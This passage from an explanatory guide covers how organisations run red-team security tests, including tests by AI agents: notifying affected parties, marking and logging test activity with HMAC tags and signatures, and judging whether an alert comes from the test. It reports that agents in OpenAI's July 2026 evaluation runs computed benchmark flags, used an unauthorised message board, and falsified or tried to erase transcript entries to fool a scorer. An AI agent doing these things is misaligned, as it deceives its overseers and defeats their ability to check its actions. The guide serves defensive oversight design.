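- **Owners of connected systems**, such as subsidiaries, suppliers and business partners. The ECB wants the tested firm to inform those included in the test confidentially, and it recommends contracts that allow testing on suppliers' equipment. If testers will try to enter a building, TrustedSec insists that its owners know.

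Some of these companies have to give permission for the test, and notifying them isn't enough. GitLab's red team treats the outside systems that the company uses for its business as valid targets, but gets the owner's permission where necessary.

More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. The control team can limit what a leak would reveal by telling each company only what it needs to know. A landlord needs to know when someone may try to get past reception, but not which database the red team is after.

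### What a notice should contain

A notice should let someone who knows nothing else about the test decide what to do about an alert. It needs to give the test's start and end times, with a time zone. It also needs to describe the scope as far as it affects the recipient: which systems or accounts the red team may attack, where the attack will come from, and what is off limits.

The notice should name a contact and a deputy, and give phone numbers that someone will answer whenever the test is running. Hencinski and colleagues recommend exchanging mobile numbers and setting up conference lines before the test begins. The notice should come from someone the recipient already deals with, or the recipient should check it by calling a number they already have, because an intruder could send a fake test notice.

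Finally, the notice should say who has authority to stop the test and whether the recipient may block the activity without asking first. An outside company should normally be free to do so, since it is protecting its own systems and customers. A notice to a cloud host might read:

> From 08:00 on 2 March to 18:00 on 13 March (UTC), our red team will attack three servers from two addresses, all listed below. It has no permission to attack any other system. Please call the control team lead or her deputy about anything unexpected. Either can stop the test at any hour. If you believe the traffic is causing harm, you may block it before calling. Please do not forward this notice.

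The e-mail behind the 2012 leak at Y-12 lacked a sentence like the last one.

### The extra people an AI test needs

The ECB's control team guidance does not cover AI, so the roles below are a proposed extension, not established practice. The lead can halt human testers with a telephone call, but needs someone with technical access to the systems a test agent runs on to halt the agent.

**Someone who can halt the run** has to know about the test. In a laboratory this is likely to be the engineer or researcher who launched the evaluation, who may have no other connection with the security staff. That person also has to be able to find and stop any programs the agent has started on other machines, because these can keep running after the model is stopped.

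**Someone who can revoke the agent's credentials** has to know about the test. These credentials include the accounts and access keys the testers issued to the agent, and any passwords it stole, which still work after the run ends. Revoking them all may take more than one person, since the testers can cancel their own keys but only the owner of a target system can reset its passwords.

**Someone who controls the agent's connections** needs to know about the test. If the agent appears to have gone beyond its permitted targets, cutting its network access may be the quickest way to limit harm while others work out what it has done. This person can also preserve the logs, which the control team will need because the agent's account of its actions may be incomplete or wrong.

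If the agent runs on another company's model, the control team also needs a contact at the model provider, because the provider can cut off the agent's access to the model. That would stop the agent from choosing further steps, but it would not undo the steps already taken. One person may be able to fill several of these roles, which would fit the ECB's preference for a small team.

An agent that runs overnight needs someone on call all night. The ECB's estimate of 10 to 30 hours a week for the lead would not cover that, so the organisation must either arrange shifts or run the agent only when someone who can stop it is on duty. GitLab's red team tries to avoid triggering urgent call-outs outside normal working hours, and a timetable could impose the same limit on an agent. Continuous testing needs a permanent rota. GitLab's *Red Team Stealth Operations* describes some operations by human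 testers that continue with new tactics after detection. A control team that people join for a few months would not suit a test like that.

In a capability evaluation, the monitoring team should know about the run anyway, so the team could also have the power to stop it without asking. A needless halt wastes some computing time and may mean repeating the run, but this is usually much less harmful than letting an agent carry on attacking a stranger's server. Similarly, GitLab's red team suspends activities as soon as it suspects that they have affected live systems.

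Some of the controls for stopping a test can be automatic. The European Commission lists "scope and date kill switches" among the measures that testers must carry out, which presumably means controls that disable the attack tools outside the agreed targets or after the agreed end date. A test agent could have the same controls, enforced by the network and the account system so that they don't depend on the agent following instructions. The control team should try both the automatic and the manual controls before the test by starting a harmless run, halting it, and checking that its programs have stopped and its credentials no longer work.

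## How can test activity be marked and recorded?

The people who can stop a test need a way to recognise its activity. A test marker is an identifier attached to the activity, such as a source address, an account or a tag in a request. The test record is a time-stamped log of what the red team did, from where, and against which target. An analyst can look for the marker in an alert, and the control team can then check the alert against the record.

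At best, a marker shows that the activity came from someone with access to a particular machine, password or key, and an intruder may have gained the same access. A marker also reveals an unannounced test to any analysts who can read it.

### Addresses, accounts and time windows

The simplest marker is the internet address the attack comes from. Anyone with the red team's list of addresses can compare it with firewall or server logs. A match shows that the traffic passed through a listed machine. Outsiders can't easily fake an address in a two-way connection, because the replies would go to the real machine, but they can break into that machine and attack from there.

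Rented addresses are weaker evidence. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that a cloud platform owns the addresses its customers use, so little ties an address to the company renting the machine. If the red team gives up a machine after a test and nobody updates the list, the next customer may get an address that the analysts still trust.

An address list also works best for the first step of an attack. Once the red team controls a workstation inside the network, its next attacks come from that workstation, which isn't on the list. Test agents can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, so a list of OpenAI's own addresses would not have covered that traffic.

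Dedicated accounts can be easier to follow, because login records show the account name whichever machine the tester uses. A matching name proves that someone had the account's password or access key. If several testers share an account, the logs don't show which of them did what. OpenAI had this problem because many research workloads used the same credential. Each run should therefore have its own account. Even then, the red team's activity is unmarked when it uses a stolen employee account, and stealing one is often a goal of the test. That account's log then mixes the employee's normal work with the attack.

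Any activity outside the agreed time window is unauthorised, even if it comes from the red team. Activity inside the window may still be a real attack, because an intruder may happen to attack during those hours or may have read the notice. Anyone with the notice can check an event against the window, as long as the clocks agree. An analyst working in local time could wrongly place an event an hour outside a window given in UTC. A time window does not help with the GitLab operations that run continuously.

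### Request headers and file hashes

Testers can mark a web request by putting a run number in a header, which is a line of information at the start of the request. The web application can log this header, but a network sensor that sees only encrypted traffic can't read it. The header proves very little about whether a request came from the testers, because anyone who knows the run number can add the same header. Meunier and Major make the same criticism of the User-Agent header, which a program uses to identify itself. Many attack steps, such as logging in to a file server, have no web header.

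When testers send hostile prompts to an AI model, the tag should go in the header or another field outside the model's input. If the prompt includes a tag such as "red-team test 14", the model may respond differently than it would to an attacker, which would make the test results misleading.

A file hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. The red team can list the hashes of its tools before the test, and security software can record the hash of each program that runs. A match shows, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical, but it doesn't show who ran the program. An intruder who finds the red team's tool on a server can run it, and the recorded hash will be the same. If the tool is publicly available, criminals may already have it.

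Hashes can also miss test files, because changing a single byte produces a different hash. Human testers often adapt their tools during a test, and a test agent may write a new script every few minutes. Nobody can list the hashes of these new files in advance, so the systems around the agent have to record them as the files appear.

If the monitoring team knows about the test, the two teams can agree on some of these markers beforehand. When GitLab plans a purple-team exercise, its profile of the imagined attacker includes indicators of compromise, which are traces an attack leaves behind, such as addresses and hashes. GitLab then logs the final details in Vectr, a tool for tracking such exercises.

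### Markers that strangers can check

All of these markers work only if the reader has a list or a notice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published one scheme for readers without either and is working on another. Neither scheme was designed for red teaming.

In *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511), Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman propose a way for researchers who measure the internet to identify the unsolicited packets they send, known as probes, so that anyone who notices one can find out what it is for and whom to contact. The researcher publishes a text file called probing.txt at a fixed location on a web server, with a contact, an expiry date and a one-line description. An investigator can find the file from the probe's source address. The researcher can also put the file's web address, an email address or a telephone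 number in the packet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre identifies its own vulnerability scans in a similar way.

Anyone can read these markers, so they suit an announced scan better than a secret test. A file on the server at the source address shows that whoever controls that server claims the probes. A contact inside a packet does not by itself show who sent it, because an attacker can insert an innocent researcher's telephone number, and that person would then receive the complaints. Vyncke and colleagues therefore advise recipients who can't confirm a marker to treat the traffic as unmarked. If a researcher uses both methods, the recipient can compare the two claims.

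The file method fails when many machines share an address or the sender doesn't own the address. The packet method can affect the measurement because some equipment discards packets that carry unexpected data. Vyncke and colleagues also advise against using a fixed string to announce the marker, since devices along the route may treat packets containing it differently. A red team that put the same string in every attack might similarly learn how the network handles the string, and an analyst could write a detection rule for it.

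The newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets AI agents and other automated programs sign their web requests. It was still a draft in September 2026, although some services already send signatures in an earlier format. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Each request carries the signature, an expiry time and the web address of the public key, which the receiving site fetches to check the signature.

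A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed the relevant parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A red team could use a signature to show that a request came from its agent, but the site would still need separate confirmation that the test had permission.

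An attacker can also copy a signature. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the site's name, and anyone who captures such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The agent can tie the signature more closely to one request by also signing the page address and the method, which indicates whether the request reads or sends data, but protecting the request's content takes a further step.

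A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but the draft provides no way to warn sites that have saved a copy, so they may accept the thief's signatures until they next refresh that copy. Two agents that share a key look the same, so Meunier and Major recommend separate keys if the operator wants to tell them apart.

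As the draft makes clear, an unsigned request is not evidence of an attack, because most web traffic has no signature. The same caution applies to test markers. If an event lacks a marker, the red team may have forgotten to add it, an agent may have gone out of bounds, or the event may be unrelated to the test.

### A sealed marker

In an unannounced test, the control team needs a marker that it can read but the analysts can't. One way to make one is with HMAC, a standard method for combining a secret key with a message to produce a fixed-length string. Anyone with the key and the message can recompute the string. Without the key, the string looks random, and seeing the strings for other messages doesn't help predict it. The design below is a proposal for using HMAC in red-team tests.

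Suppose a test agent has permission to attack a company's staff website, hr-portal, during run A-17. Before the run, the control team generates a random secret key, *K*, and stores it where neither the red team nor the agent can reach it. It then writes a message containing the run, the time window and the target:

`A-17 | 2026-03-04 02:00–03:00 UTC | hr-portal`

The tag is a shortened HMAC of this message:

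**tag = first 64 bits of HMAC(*K*, run | window | target)**

A 64-bit tag is 16 characters long in hexadecimal, such as `7c1e90b25fd8a346` (an invented value). Each test request carries the tag in a field where random strings are normal, such as a request identifier, because the analysts would soon notice a special field that appeared only in test requests.

At 02:14 an analyst sees a suspicious login attempt, and the control team hears about it. The log shows the time, the target and the tag, but not the run. If 40 runs are active, the control team computes the 40 possible tags for that hour and target, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Only the tag for run A-17 matches the one in the log. A randomly guessed tag would have a 40 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching one of the 40, or about one in 460 quadrillion.

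However, an intruder can copy a valid tag instead of guessing one. Suppose an intruder inside hr-portal reads the tag in its logs at 02:20, then sends hr-portal a request with the same tag at 02:40. When the control team recomputes the tag, it matches, because the run, hour and target are the same and the tag doesn't depend on who sent the request.

The copied tag would fail after 03:00 or against a different server. A five-minute window would give the intruder less time to use it. The control team could also add a serial number to the message, so that each request has its own tag and a repeated tag is suspicious. Even so, the control team can use a match only to find the run in the test record, which then has to contain an action that explains the alert.

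### Keeping the key away from the agent

The agent's requests need to carry tags, but the agent must never have the key used to compute them. With the key, it could compute a valid tag for any server at any time, including servers it has no permission to attack. Out-of-bounds test activity could then carry valid tags, just as authorised activity does. An intruder who broke into the agent's machine could also take the key and produce valid tags.

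Test agents have already defeated a check that relied on HMAC. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July 2026 ExploitGym runs in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a "flag", a string derived with HMAC. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. One agent confirmed that a calculated flag matched the real one with the default seed, which suggests that the benchmark's secret had not been kept secret.

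A gateway outside the agent's sandbox can attach the tags instead. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which checks whether the target is permitted, adds the tag and passes the request on. If the agent finds a route around the gateway, its traffic has no tag and can't pass as authorised. The gateway could be attacked, so a separate system should hold the key and send the gateway finished tags for permitted targets only.

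The gateway can mark only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent takes over a workstation and attacks other machines from there, those attacks carry no tag even when they are within scope. The control team would have to identify them from the test record.

Meunier and Major forbid HMAC signatures in Web Bot Auth, because anyone who can check one can also create one. This matters less inside one organisation, where the control team both creates and checks the tags, but it limits what a tag can prove to an outsider. A cloud host, for example, cannot tell whether the control team computed the tag before the attack or afterwards. Before the run, the control team could give the list of tags to someone independent, such as the test manager in a TIBER-EU test.

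### What a test record should contain

Each entry in the test record should let someone who wasn't at the test connect an action to a log line. The table gives two invented entries from the same test. The first records a human operator copying a file, and the second records the agent's login attempt at 02:14.

| Field | Human operator | Test agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test and run | RT-02, session 5 | RT-02, run A-17 |
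| Start and end (UTC) | 4 March 2026, 10:31:08 to 10:31:52 | 4 March 2026, 02:14:07 to 02:14:09 |
| Who or what acted | Operator 2 | Model X, version 3, agent 6 of 12, launched by Engineer 1 |
| Source | Red-team laptop 2, 192.0.2.15 | Sandbox 4, through gateway 192.0.2.40 |
| Credential | Test account rt-op2 | Employee account hr-417, password found in tool call 288 |
| Action | Copied a dummy payroll file | Tool call 312: sent a login request |
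| Destination | File server files-03 | Website hr-portal, port 443 |
| Permission | Scope item 4 | Scope item 7 |
| Marker | Source address and account | Tag 7c1e90b25fd8a346 |
| Result | File copied | Login refused |
| Left behind | Copy of the file on laptop 2 | Nothing |
| Recorded by | Screen and command recorder on laptop 2 | Gateway, with a copy from the system that runs the agent |

The record has to include failed actions, because a refused login can raise an alert too. It also needs to list what the tester left behind. A program that a red team forgets on a server may raise alerts weeks later, when nobody remembers the test. The credential field should identify the account and describe how the tester got access to it, but never contain the password, since an intruder who reached the record could use it.

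The agent's entry needs more detail about who acted, because many copies of the same model can work at once. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board during the July runs, so an investigator would have learned very little from the model's name. The run and agent numbers identify the copy, and the tool call number shows where the action came in its work. The entry also names the person who launched the run, so the control team knows whom to call.

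These details should be in separate, searchable fields so that a control team can quickly find out, for example, which run contacted a particular server at 02:14. Transcripts can take much more work to analyze. METR received about 1,300 extremely long ones and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models over six days. A database search could not have done this analysis, because the investigators were studying the reasoning in the transcripts.

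The full transcript, including any reasoning the model writes before it acts, is still worth keeping alongside the record. METR found that agents in the July runs stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. Such reasoning can help explain an action, though it can't prove that the action took place.

### Why the agent must not keep its own log

A human tester may forget to record a step or write down the wrong time, and a test agent may have a reason to falsify the record. METR studied agents that wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. At least 20 per cent of them showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Wherever METR could see a reason, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers, but a false entry would also mislead a human investigator.

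METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it evaluated, that an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small-scale tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases, and it can't rule out more sophisticated spoofing that it didn't notice.

The figure is weak evidence of how often AI agents falsify logs in general, because the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where others had shared the means of spoofing, and many of those agents were trying to cheat on impossible tasks. But it shows that a transcript can be wrong about what an agent did even when nobody has edited it afterwards.

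OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It acknowledges that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or logs. But it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR, however, found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both can be true if graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it observed. An organisation designing its own test record should keep a second source in case the record is altered, as METR found, because doing so is much less trouble than an investigation that relies on a false log.

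The second source has to be outside the agent's control. The system that runs the agent can log each tool call before it enters the sandbox, to record what the agent requested. The network gateway can log each connection, and the target can log what it received. If the transcript records the agent reading a local file while the gateway log shows a connection to another company's server, the control team knows something is wrong. To hide the connection, the agent would have to falsify both the transcript and the gateway log consistently.

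The agent also shouldn't be able to change a log after the event. METR found that some agents realised they could edit or delete the logs in their own container, the isolated environment where they ran commands, but correctly concluded that those weren't the authoritative copy. Other agents looked for ways to remove earlier entries from the real transcript, and METR saw no evidence that they had succeeded by 13 July. Immediately sending each entry to a separate store, where entries can be added but not changed, protects the log even if the agent later takes over its own machine.

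A hash chain can reveal changes made by someone who gets into the store. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering one entry breaks its link to the next. If the control team regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside the test, an intruder can't recompute the whole chain without detection. But the chain can't reveal that an entry was false when it arrived, or that an entry never reached the store.

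### A register for continuous testing

A notice listing addresses and dates works for a two-week test with three targets, but it would be useless for GitLab's smaller, spontaneous red-team attacks. According to GitLab's *Opportunistic Attacks*, these can happen at any time, from any source address and against anything the company manages, without prior approval or notice.

Continuous testing by AI agents would also generate more notices than anyone would read. An organisation that starts 40 runs a night would have to send 14,600 a year. Instead, the software that starts each run can write an entry in a machine-readable register, and monitoring tools can look up the entry when they raise an alert.

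Each register entry should identify the run and give the same details as a notice. It should expire automatically unless the software renews it, for example every ten minutes, so that a crashed run soon loses its permission to attack. The control team needs both the register, which lists what a run may do, and the test record, which shows what it did.

For Web Bot Auth, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a "Signature Agent Card" in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. The card is a public, machine-readable file giving an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. An expected rate would also be useful in a test register. If a run is registered as making about 50 login attempts an hour and the logs show 5,000, someone should look into it, even if the target and account are correct. Unlike the card, the register should be private, because anyone who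 reads it can learn which attacks the organisation expects to see.

Some of the necessary automation already exists. GitLab tries to automate the attack steps in its purple-team exercises, using its own software pipelines or MITRE Caldera, a tool that runs simulated attacks. A pipeline that launches an attack could also write the register entry. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop evaluations by the type of workload, agent or task. Those tools will presumably need similar labels on every run, so that responders can identify all the runs of an evaluation and stop them.

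The register also needs protection, because an intruder who can add an entry can make an attack look like an authorised test, and a test agent that can edit its own entry can extend the scope of its test. Only the software that launches tests should be able to write to the register, within limits that a person has approved, and every change should go into a separate log. If the analysts aren't supposed to know about a run, its entry has to be in a part of the register that only the control team can read.

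### What suppression rules hide

Once the monitoring tools can read the register, a suppression rule can block alerts for every event that appears to come from a test. Analysts who get hundreds of test alerts a night will probably want such a rule, but it also suppresses alerts about any intruder or out-of-bounds activity that matches it.

Suppose an agent has permission to attack three of a company's 400 servers, and a rule suppresses all alerts about activity from the agent's address. The rule hides the expected alerts on the three servers, but it also hides any alerts on the other 397, which would show the monitoring team that the agent had left its scope. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can also attack all 400 servers without raising an alert tied to that address.

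Adding the target to the rule removes much of this blind spot, and adding the account and time window removes more. Some of it always remains, because an intruder can use the same account against the same target during that window. Rules also tend to stay active after their tests end. If a test runs for two hours a night but its rule is active all day, the rule hides matching events for 22 hours a day when no test is running.

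Besides leaving the analysts' response untested, suppression can leave the detection tools untested too, if the rule discards events before the tools examine them.

It is safer to keep every alert and attach the matching register entry to it. The alert can have a low priority if its source, account, target, time and rate all agree with the entry. If the source matches but the target doesn't, the priority should go up, because the most likely explanations are that the agent has gone out of bounds or that an intruder is using a test machine. Analysts can review a random sample of the low-priority alerts, perhaps one in 20, to check that the labels are right.

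Some alerts should keep their normal priority even when everything matches, including alerts about changes to the logs or the register, new administrator accounts and connections to outside companies. A test may have permission to do some of these things, in which case analysts will lose a few minutes checking. The checks are still worthwhile because an agent or an intruder could use the same steps to escape the controls on the test.

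## How does an analyst decide whether an alert comes from the test?

In an announced test, the analyst can look up the alert in the test record and ask the red team about anything that doesn't fit. In an unannounced test, the analyst treats the alert as an attack while the control team checks in the background whether the red team caused it. The steps are similar in both cases. Someone preserves the evidence, the response continues, and someone asks through an agreed channel whether the alert came from the test. The control team then compares the alert with the test record and gives a verdict. If no answer arrives, a default applies. These steps combine practices that several organisations use with human red teams, and using them with test agents is a proposal.

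### Preserve the evidence and keep responding

The analyst first saves whatever might disappear, such as log entries, the list of running programs, the contents of memory and any suspicious files. Restarting a computer wipes its memory, and reinstalling the operating system destroys most of the rest. TrustedSec would rather move a suspect laptop to an isolated part of the network than reinstall it, because reinstalling keeps the user from working for hours or days. Isolation also preserves the files for whoever has to find out where they came from.

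Analysts often upload suspicious files to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal. Tyler Hudak, who leads incident response at TrustedSec, says they should never do this during an investigation. Attackers watch these sites and will learn that they have been caught. The sites also share files with outsiders, who may work out which organisation is under attack.

The analyst should also record when they collected each item, because the dates on the files may be false. In 2023 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran an unannounced test against a large federal organisation. To blend in, its red team altered file timestamps and disguised its tools as legitimate software. On some servers the command log recorded only a program's name, so a malicious copy of splunkd looked the same in the log as the real program. The red team left the system logs intact, however, so that the defenders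 could later reconstruct the whole intrusion.

The security team keeps responding to an alert while someone checks whether it comes from the test. SpecterOps' *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026) describes how some clients' security teams recognised the traffic between the red team's tools and its control server, but took 24 to 48 hours to block the domain. By then the red team had moved to a new one. SpecterOps sells such exercises and doesn't give the number of clients, but the example is believable. If those teams had asked about the traffic and stood down when they heard it was a test, they would not have discovered how slow their blocking was.

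Analysts can take small, reversible steps before they know whether an alert comes from the test. For attacks from the internet, TrustedSec recommends following the standard procedure, including blocking the source addresses and domains. Steps that could interrupt an important service need more care, and the control team should know about them beforehand.

### Asking the question at GitLab

GitLab's red team won't answer most employees who ask "Is this the Red Team?", according to the section of that name in *How the Red Team Operates*, a page in the company's public handbook. GitLab argues that if anyone could ask, staff would lose the chance to practise identifying and investigating a threat.

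At GitLab, certain people can use three channels to ask whether an alert comes from the test. One is the private chat for an operation's trusted participants. Another is a permanent private channel for security directors and more senior staff, named #is-this-the-redteam in an earlier version of GitLab's rules, where they can ask without already knowing that a test is under way.

The third channel is a "Red Team Disclosure Request", which any manager can submit. Moberly (2024) introduced it in *Add Red Team "Request for Disclosure" Process* for managers who are not trusted participants but might still need the red team to disclose an operation. The manager must supply evidence that the activity belongs to the red team. If the evidence relates to a current operation, the red team discusses next steps in the private channels.

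An ordinary employee who suspects a test tells their manager first. An analyst's question may therefore pass through two or three people before reaching someone who can answer it, which would be too slow in an emergency. GitLab's rules allow people to use their judgement and answer quickly outside the official channels when the company's security or the well-being of its staff is at stake.

To get evidence, an analyst can ask the red team about the specific alert, giving its time, source, target and technique, along with any file or other trace. Asking only whether the red team is active this week may get a truthful yes that doesn't show whether the test caused the alert. Hencinski and colleagues give similar advice to monitoring teams that think they have found the red team: "Prove it with evidence. Don't assume!" In their experience, testers' actions don't match the documented scope surprisingly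 often, though they give no figures.

A busy tester may also agree too readily with a description that sounds familiar. Before describing the alert, the control team could therefore ask what the red team did on a particular server between 02:00 and 03:00. If the alert was for a login attempt and the tester mentions it without prompting, that is better evidence than the tester agreeing with the control team's description.

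### Comparing the alert with the test record

The control team can prepare for these questions before the test starts. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks testers to give the control team any details they know of their infrastructure, domain names, file hashes and email addresses, so that it can tell the test from a possible real attack. But the guidance also lets testers improvise with techniques that aren't in the plan, so the list soon becomes incomplete. Testers have to report progress at least weekly, and ideally daily, and the control team can use those meetings to update the list. Because the list can be out of date between meetings, the team needs the test record to check an alert that has just arrived.

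The table continues the invented example from the previous section, in which a test agent had permission to attack the staff website hr-portal between 02:00 and 03:00 UTC. All three alerts involve the stolen employee account hr-417.

| | Alert 1 | Alert 2 | Alert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 02:14:08 | 02:16:30 | 02:40:11 |
| Source | Test gateway | The agent's sandbox, bypassing the gateway | An employee's workstation |
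| Target | hr-portal | payroll-01 | hr-portal |
| Technique | Login with stolen password | Login with stolen password | Login with stolen password |
| Artefact | Valid tag | No tag | Copy of the tag from alert 1 |
| Test record | Tool call 312, permitted | Tool call 319, target not permitted | No entry |
| Verdict | Authorised test activity | Out-of-bounds test activity | Not the test |

The **times** have to agree to within a few seconds, after correcting for any difference between the clocks. An agent can make dozens of requests a minute, so an entry timed "about quarter past two" could seem to explain almost any alert from around then. The **source and target** have to match as a pair, because an intruder may use a machine that the red team also uses.

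**Technique** means what the attacker did. A password guess recorded as part of the test doesn't account for someone deleting files from the same server a moment later. **Artefacts** are traces such as files or tags. Failing to match them to the test is weak evidence that the activity isn't part of it. CISA's red team avoided reusing file names and hashes, so a list of tools from one day might not include those used the next.

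The control team shouldn't just count the matches. Alert 3 matches the test's target, technique, account and tag because the intruder copied the agent's actions. But the alert has no entry in the record and comes from an unfamiliar source, and those two differences outweigh the four matches.

Whoever makes the comparison should also have a record that the red team doesn't write. GitLab's testers log their techniques, times and source addresses, and the company also expects the security software on a compromised laptop to record their commands. For a test agent, the gateway and target logs provide this separate record.

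Sometimes the trace comes from an earlier test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment in which the red team found a web shell, a program that lets someone run commands on a web server remotely. It was left over from a programme that invited outside researchers to report security flaws. The red team used it to get into the network and immediately told the organisation's trusted agents.

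Before closing the alert, the control team has to establish who is using such a file now, as well as who put it there. The file was harmless only while nobody used it, and an intruder could have used it just as the red team did.

### Three verdicts and a default

The control team returns one of three verdicts:

- **Authorised test activity** requires a record entry for the specific action and permission for that action. In an announced test, the analyst can then stand down. In an unannounced test, the control team keeps the verdict to itself and lets the investigation continue.
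- **Out-of-bounds test activity** means the control team stops the activity and the organisation handles it as an incident. Responders need to know which systems it reached, even if this reveals the test.
- **Not the test** means the response continues. The cause may still turn out to be routine maintenance, but the responders have to establish that in the usual way.

There should be no fourth verdict of "probably ours", because it would give responders an excuse to stop looking for an intruder. If the control team can't find the entry, the answer is "not the test" until it does, even though responders may lose a few hours if a tester forgot to log a step.

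The same default should apply when nobody answers. If an organisation treated silence as confirmation of a test, it would ignore a real attack that began while the contact person was asleep. It would also have ignored any attack during the 12-hour waits that Hencinski and colleagues describe.

A deadline makes the default easier to apply. For example, the control team might call the red team's deputy after 10 minutes without an answer and halt the test after 20. An organisation should choose its own limits based on how much damage an attacker could do while it waits.

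When the tester is an AI agent, it is better to halt the run before checking whether the alert comes from the test, because the agent could make thousands of requests in 20 minutes. GitLab does much the same with human testers, pausing the exercise when someone asks whether the activity is a test.

### Answering without revealing an unannounced test

A red team that answers honestly can reveal an unannounced test without confirming it. If the team denied responsibility for activity that wasn't its own but refused to comment on activity that was, analysts would quickly learn that "no comment" meant yes.

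GitLab avoids this by giving the same answer whether or not the activity is its red team's. The red team thanks the person for their vigilance, tells them to treat suspicious activity as potentially malicious, and says it will neither confirm nor deny that the activity is its own. Other employees who are asked give much the same reply in their own words. Those who are trusted participants or security directors can then contact the red team privately.

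The drawback is that an analyst facing a real intruder isn't told "that isn't us" either. This does little harm if staff treat every suspicious event as an attack, since a denial wouldn't change their response. It is riskier if analysts privately assume that odd behaviour comes from the red team, because the standard reply won't correct that assumption.

The red team's behaviour can also reveal the test. If an attacker goes quiet two minutes after an analyst's manager asks a question, the analyst may guess that the activity is a test. The control team could disguise this by ordering occasional pauses at other times. It shouldn't delay the pause that follows a question, because the activity may be out of bounds, and stopping it matters more than secrecy.

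Members of the control team can also alert defenders to a test by visiting certain domains, so the ECB wants testers to warn the team which domains it must not visit. At GitLab, incident responders agree not to monitor the red team's laptops, cloud project or private channels to discover operations. They may still investigate these if an alert leads there. This exception is important because an intruder who took over a tester's laptop would be easy to mistake for the tester.

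It is even safer if the analyst never has to ask, because the answer could reveal the test. TrustedSec advises the organisation's contact person to check with the red team whenever the SOC starts investigating an alert. This works only if the contact person hears about the investigation promptly.

### How much does a match prove?

In an invented example, 40 alerts arrive during one night of testing. The test caused 38 of them and an intruder caused two, but the analysts don't know this.

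The analyst first compares the alert's source address with the red team's list. The address is on the list for 95 per cent of the test's alerts, and the other 5 per cent come from unlisted machines that the red team has taken over. The address is also on the list for 10 per cent of the intruder's alerts, because the intruder sometimes works through a machine that the testers use.

On average, the matched alerts include 38 × 0.95 = 36.1 from the test and 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 from the intruder. The probability that a matched alert is real is therefore:

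**0.2 / (36.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.6 per cent**

The unmatched alerts include 1.9 from the test and 1.8 from the intruder, so the probability for one of these is:

**1.8 / (1.9 + 1.8) ≈ 49 per cent**

Before the check, each alert had a 5 per cent chance of coming from a real attack. If the check finds no match, that chance rises almost tenfold, but the test still causes slightly more than half of the unmatched alerts.

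The control team can lower the figure for matched alerts by looking for the individual action in the test record. Suppose that, among alerts whose source matches, it finds a suitable entry for 98 per cent of those from the test. It also finds one by coincidence for 2 per cent of the intruder's. The 40 alerts then fall into three groups:

| Result of the checks | From the test | From the intruder | Probability that an alert is real |
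|---|---|---|---|
| Source and action match | 35.38 | 0.004 | About 0.01% |
| Source matches, action doesn't | 0.72 | 0.196 | About 21% |
| Source doesn't match | 1.90 | 1.80 | About 49% |

The second check is useful for the alerts in the middle row. About one in five of them comes from a real attack, but with only the source check they would have looked almost as safe as the alerts in the first row.

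Analysts who assume that everything is the test will miss both of the intruder's alerts. If they investigate only the alerts with an unknown source, they will look at 3.7 alerts on average and find 1.8 of the intruder's two. If they also investigate the alerts in the middle row, they will look at about one more alert a night and find nearly all of the intruder's.

The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If the intruder has taken over the red team's machine, both of the intruder's alerts will match on source. The probability that a matched alert is real is then 2 / (36.1 + 2), or about 5 per cent, so the source check provides no reassurance. Checking the actions as well would lower that probability to about 0.1 per cent, provided the intruder can't also write to the test record.

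Most nights probably have no intruder. Suppose one night in 20 is like the example, and the test causes all 40 alerts on each of the other nights. Over the 20 nights, an alert with an unknown source has about a 4 per cent chance of being real, compared with about 0.03 per cent for an alert with a matching source. An unmatched alert alone is therefore no reason to panic, but unmatched alerts are still the best place to look for a real attack.

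### Do intruders behave differently from red teams?

Analysts often recognise a red team by its tools. Software that runs simulated attacks can be especially easy to recognise, and Wirespeed, a company that monitors customers' systems, checks for known signs of it. When Wirespeed finds these signs, it tells the customer that the activity looks like a simulation but still investigates and contains it.

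In *How we handle Attack Simulations*, Wirespeed co-founder MalcomVetter admits that a test label can be wrong and hide a real attacker. He says that criminals and government hackers have long copied red teams, which copy real attackers. He doesn't cite particular cases, but the incentive is clear, since analysts who mistake an intruder for a tester may give the intruder more time.

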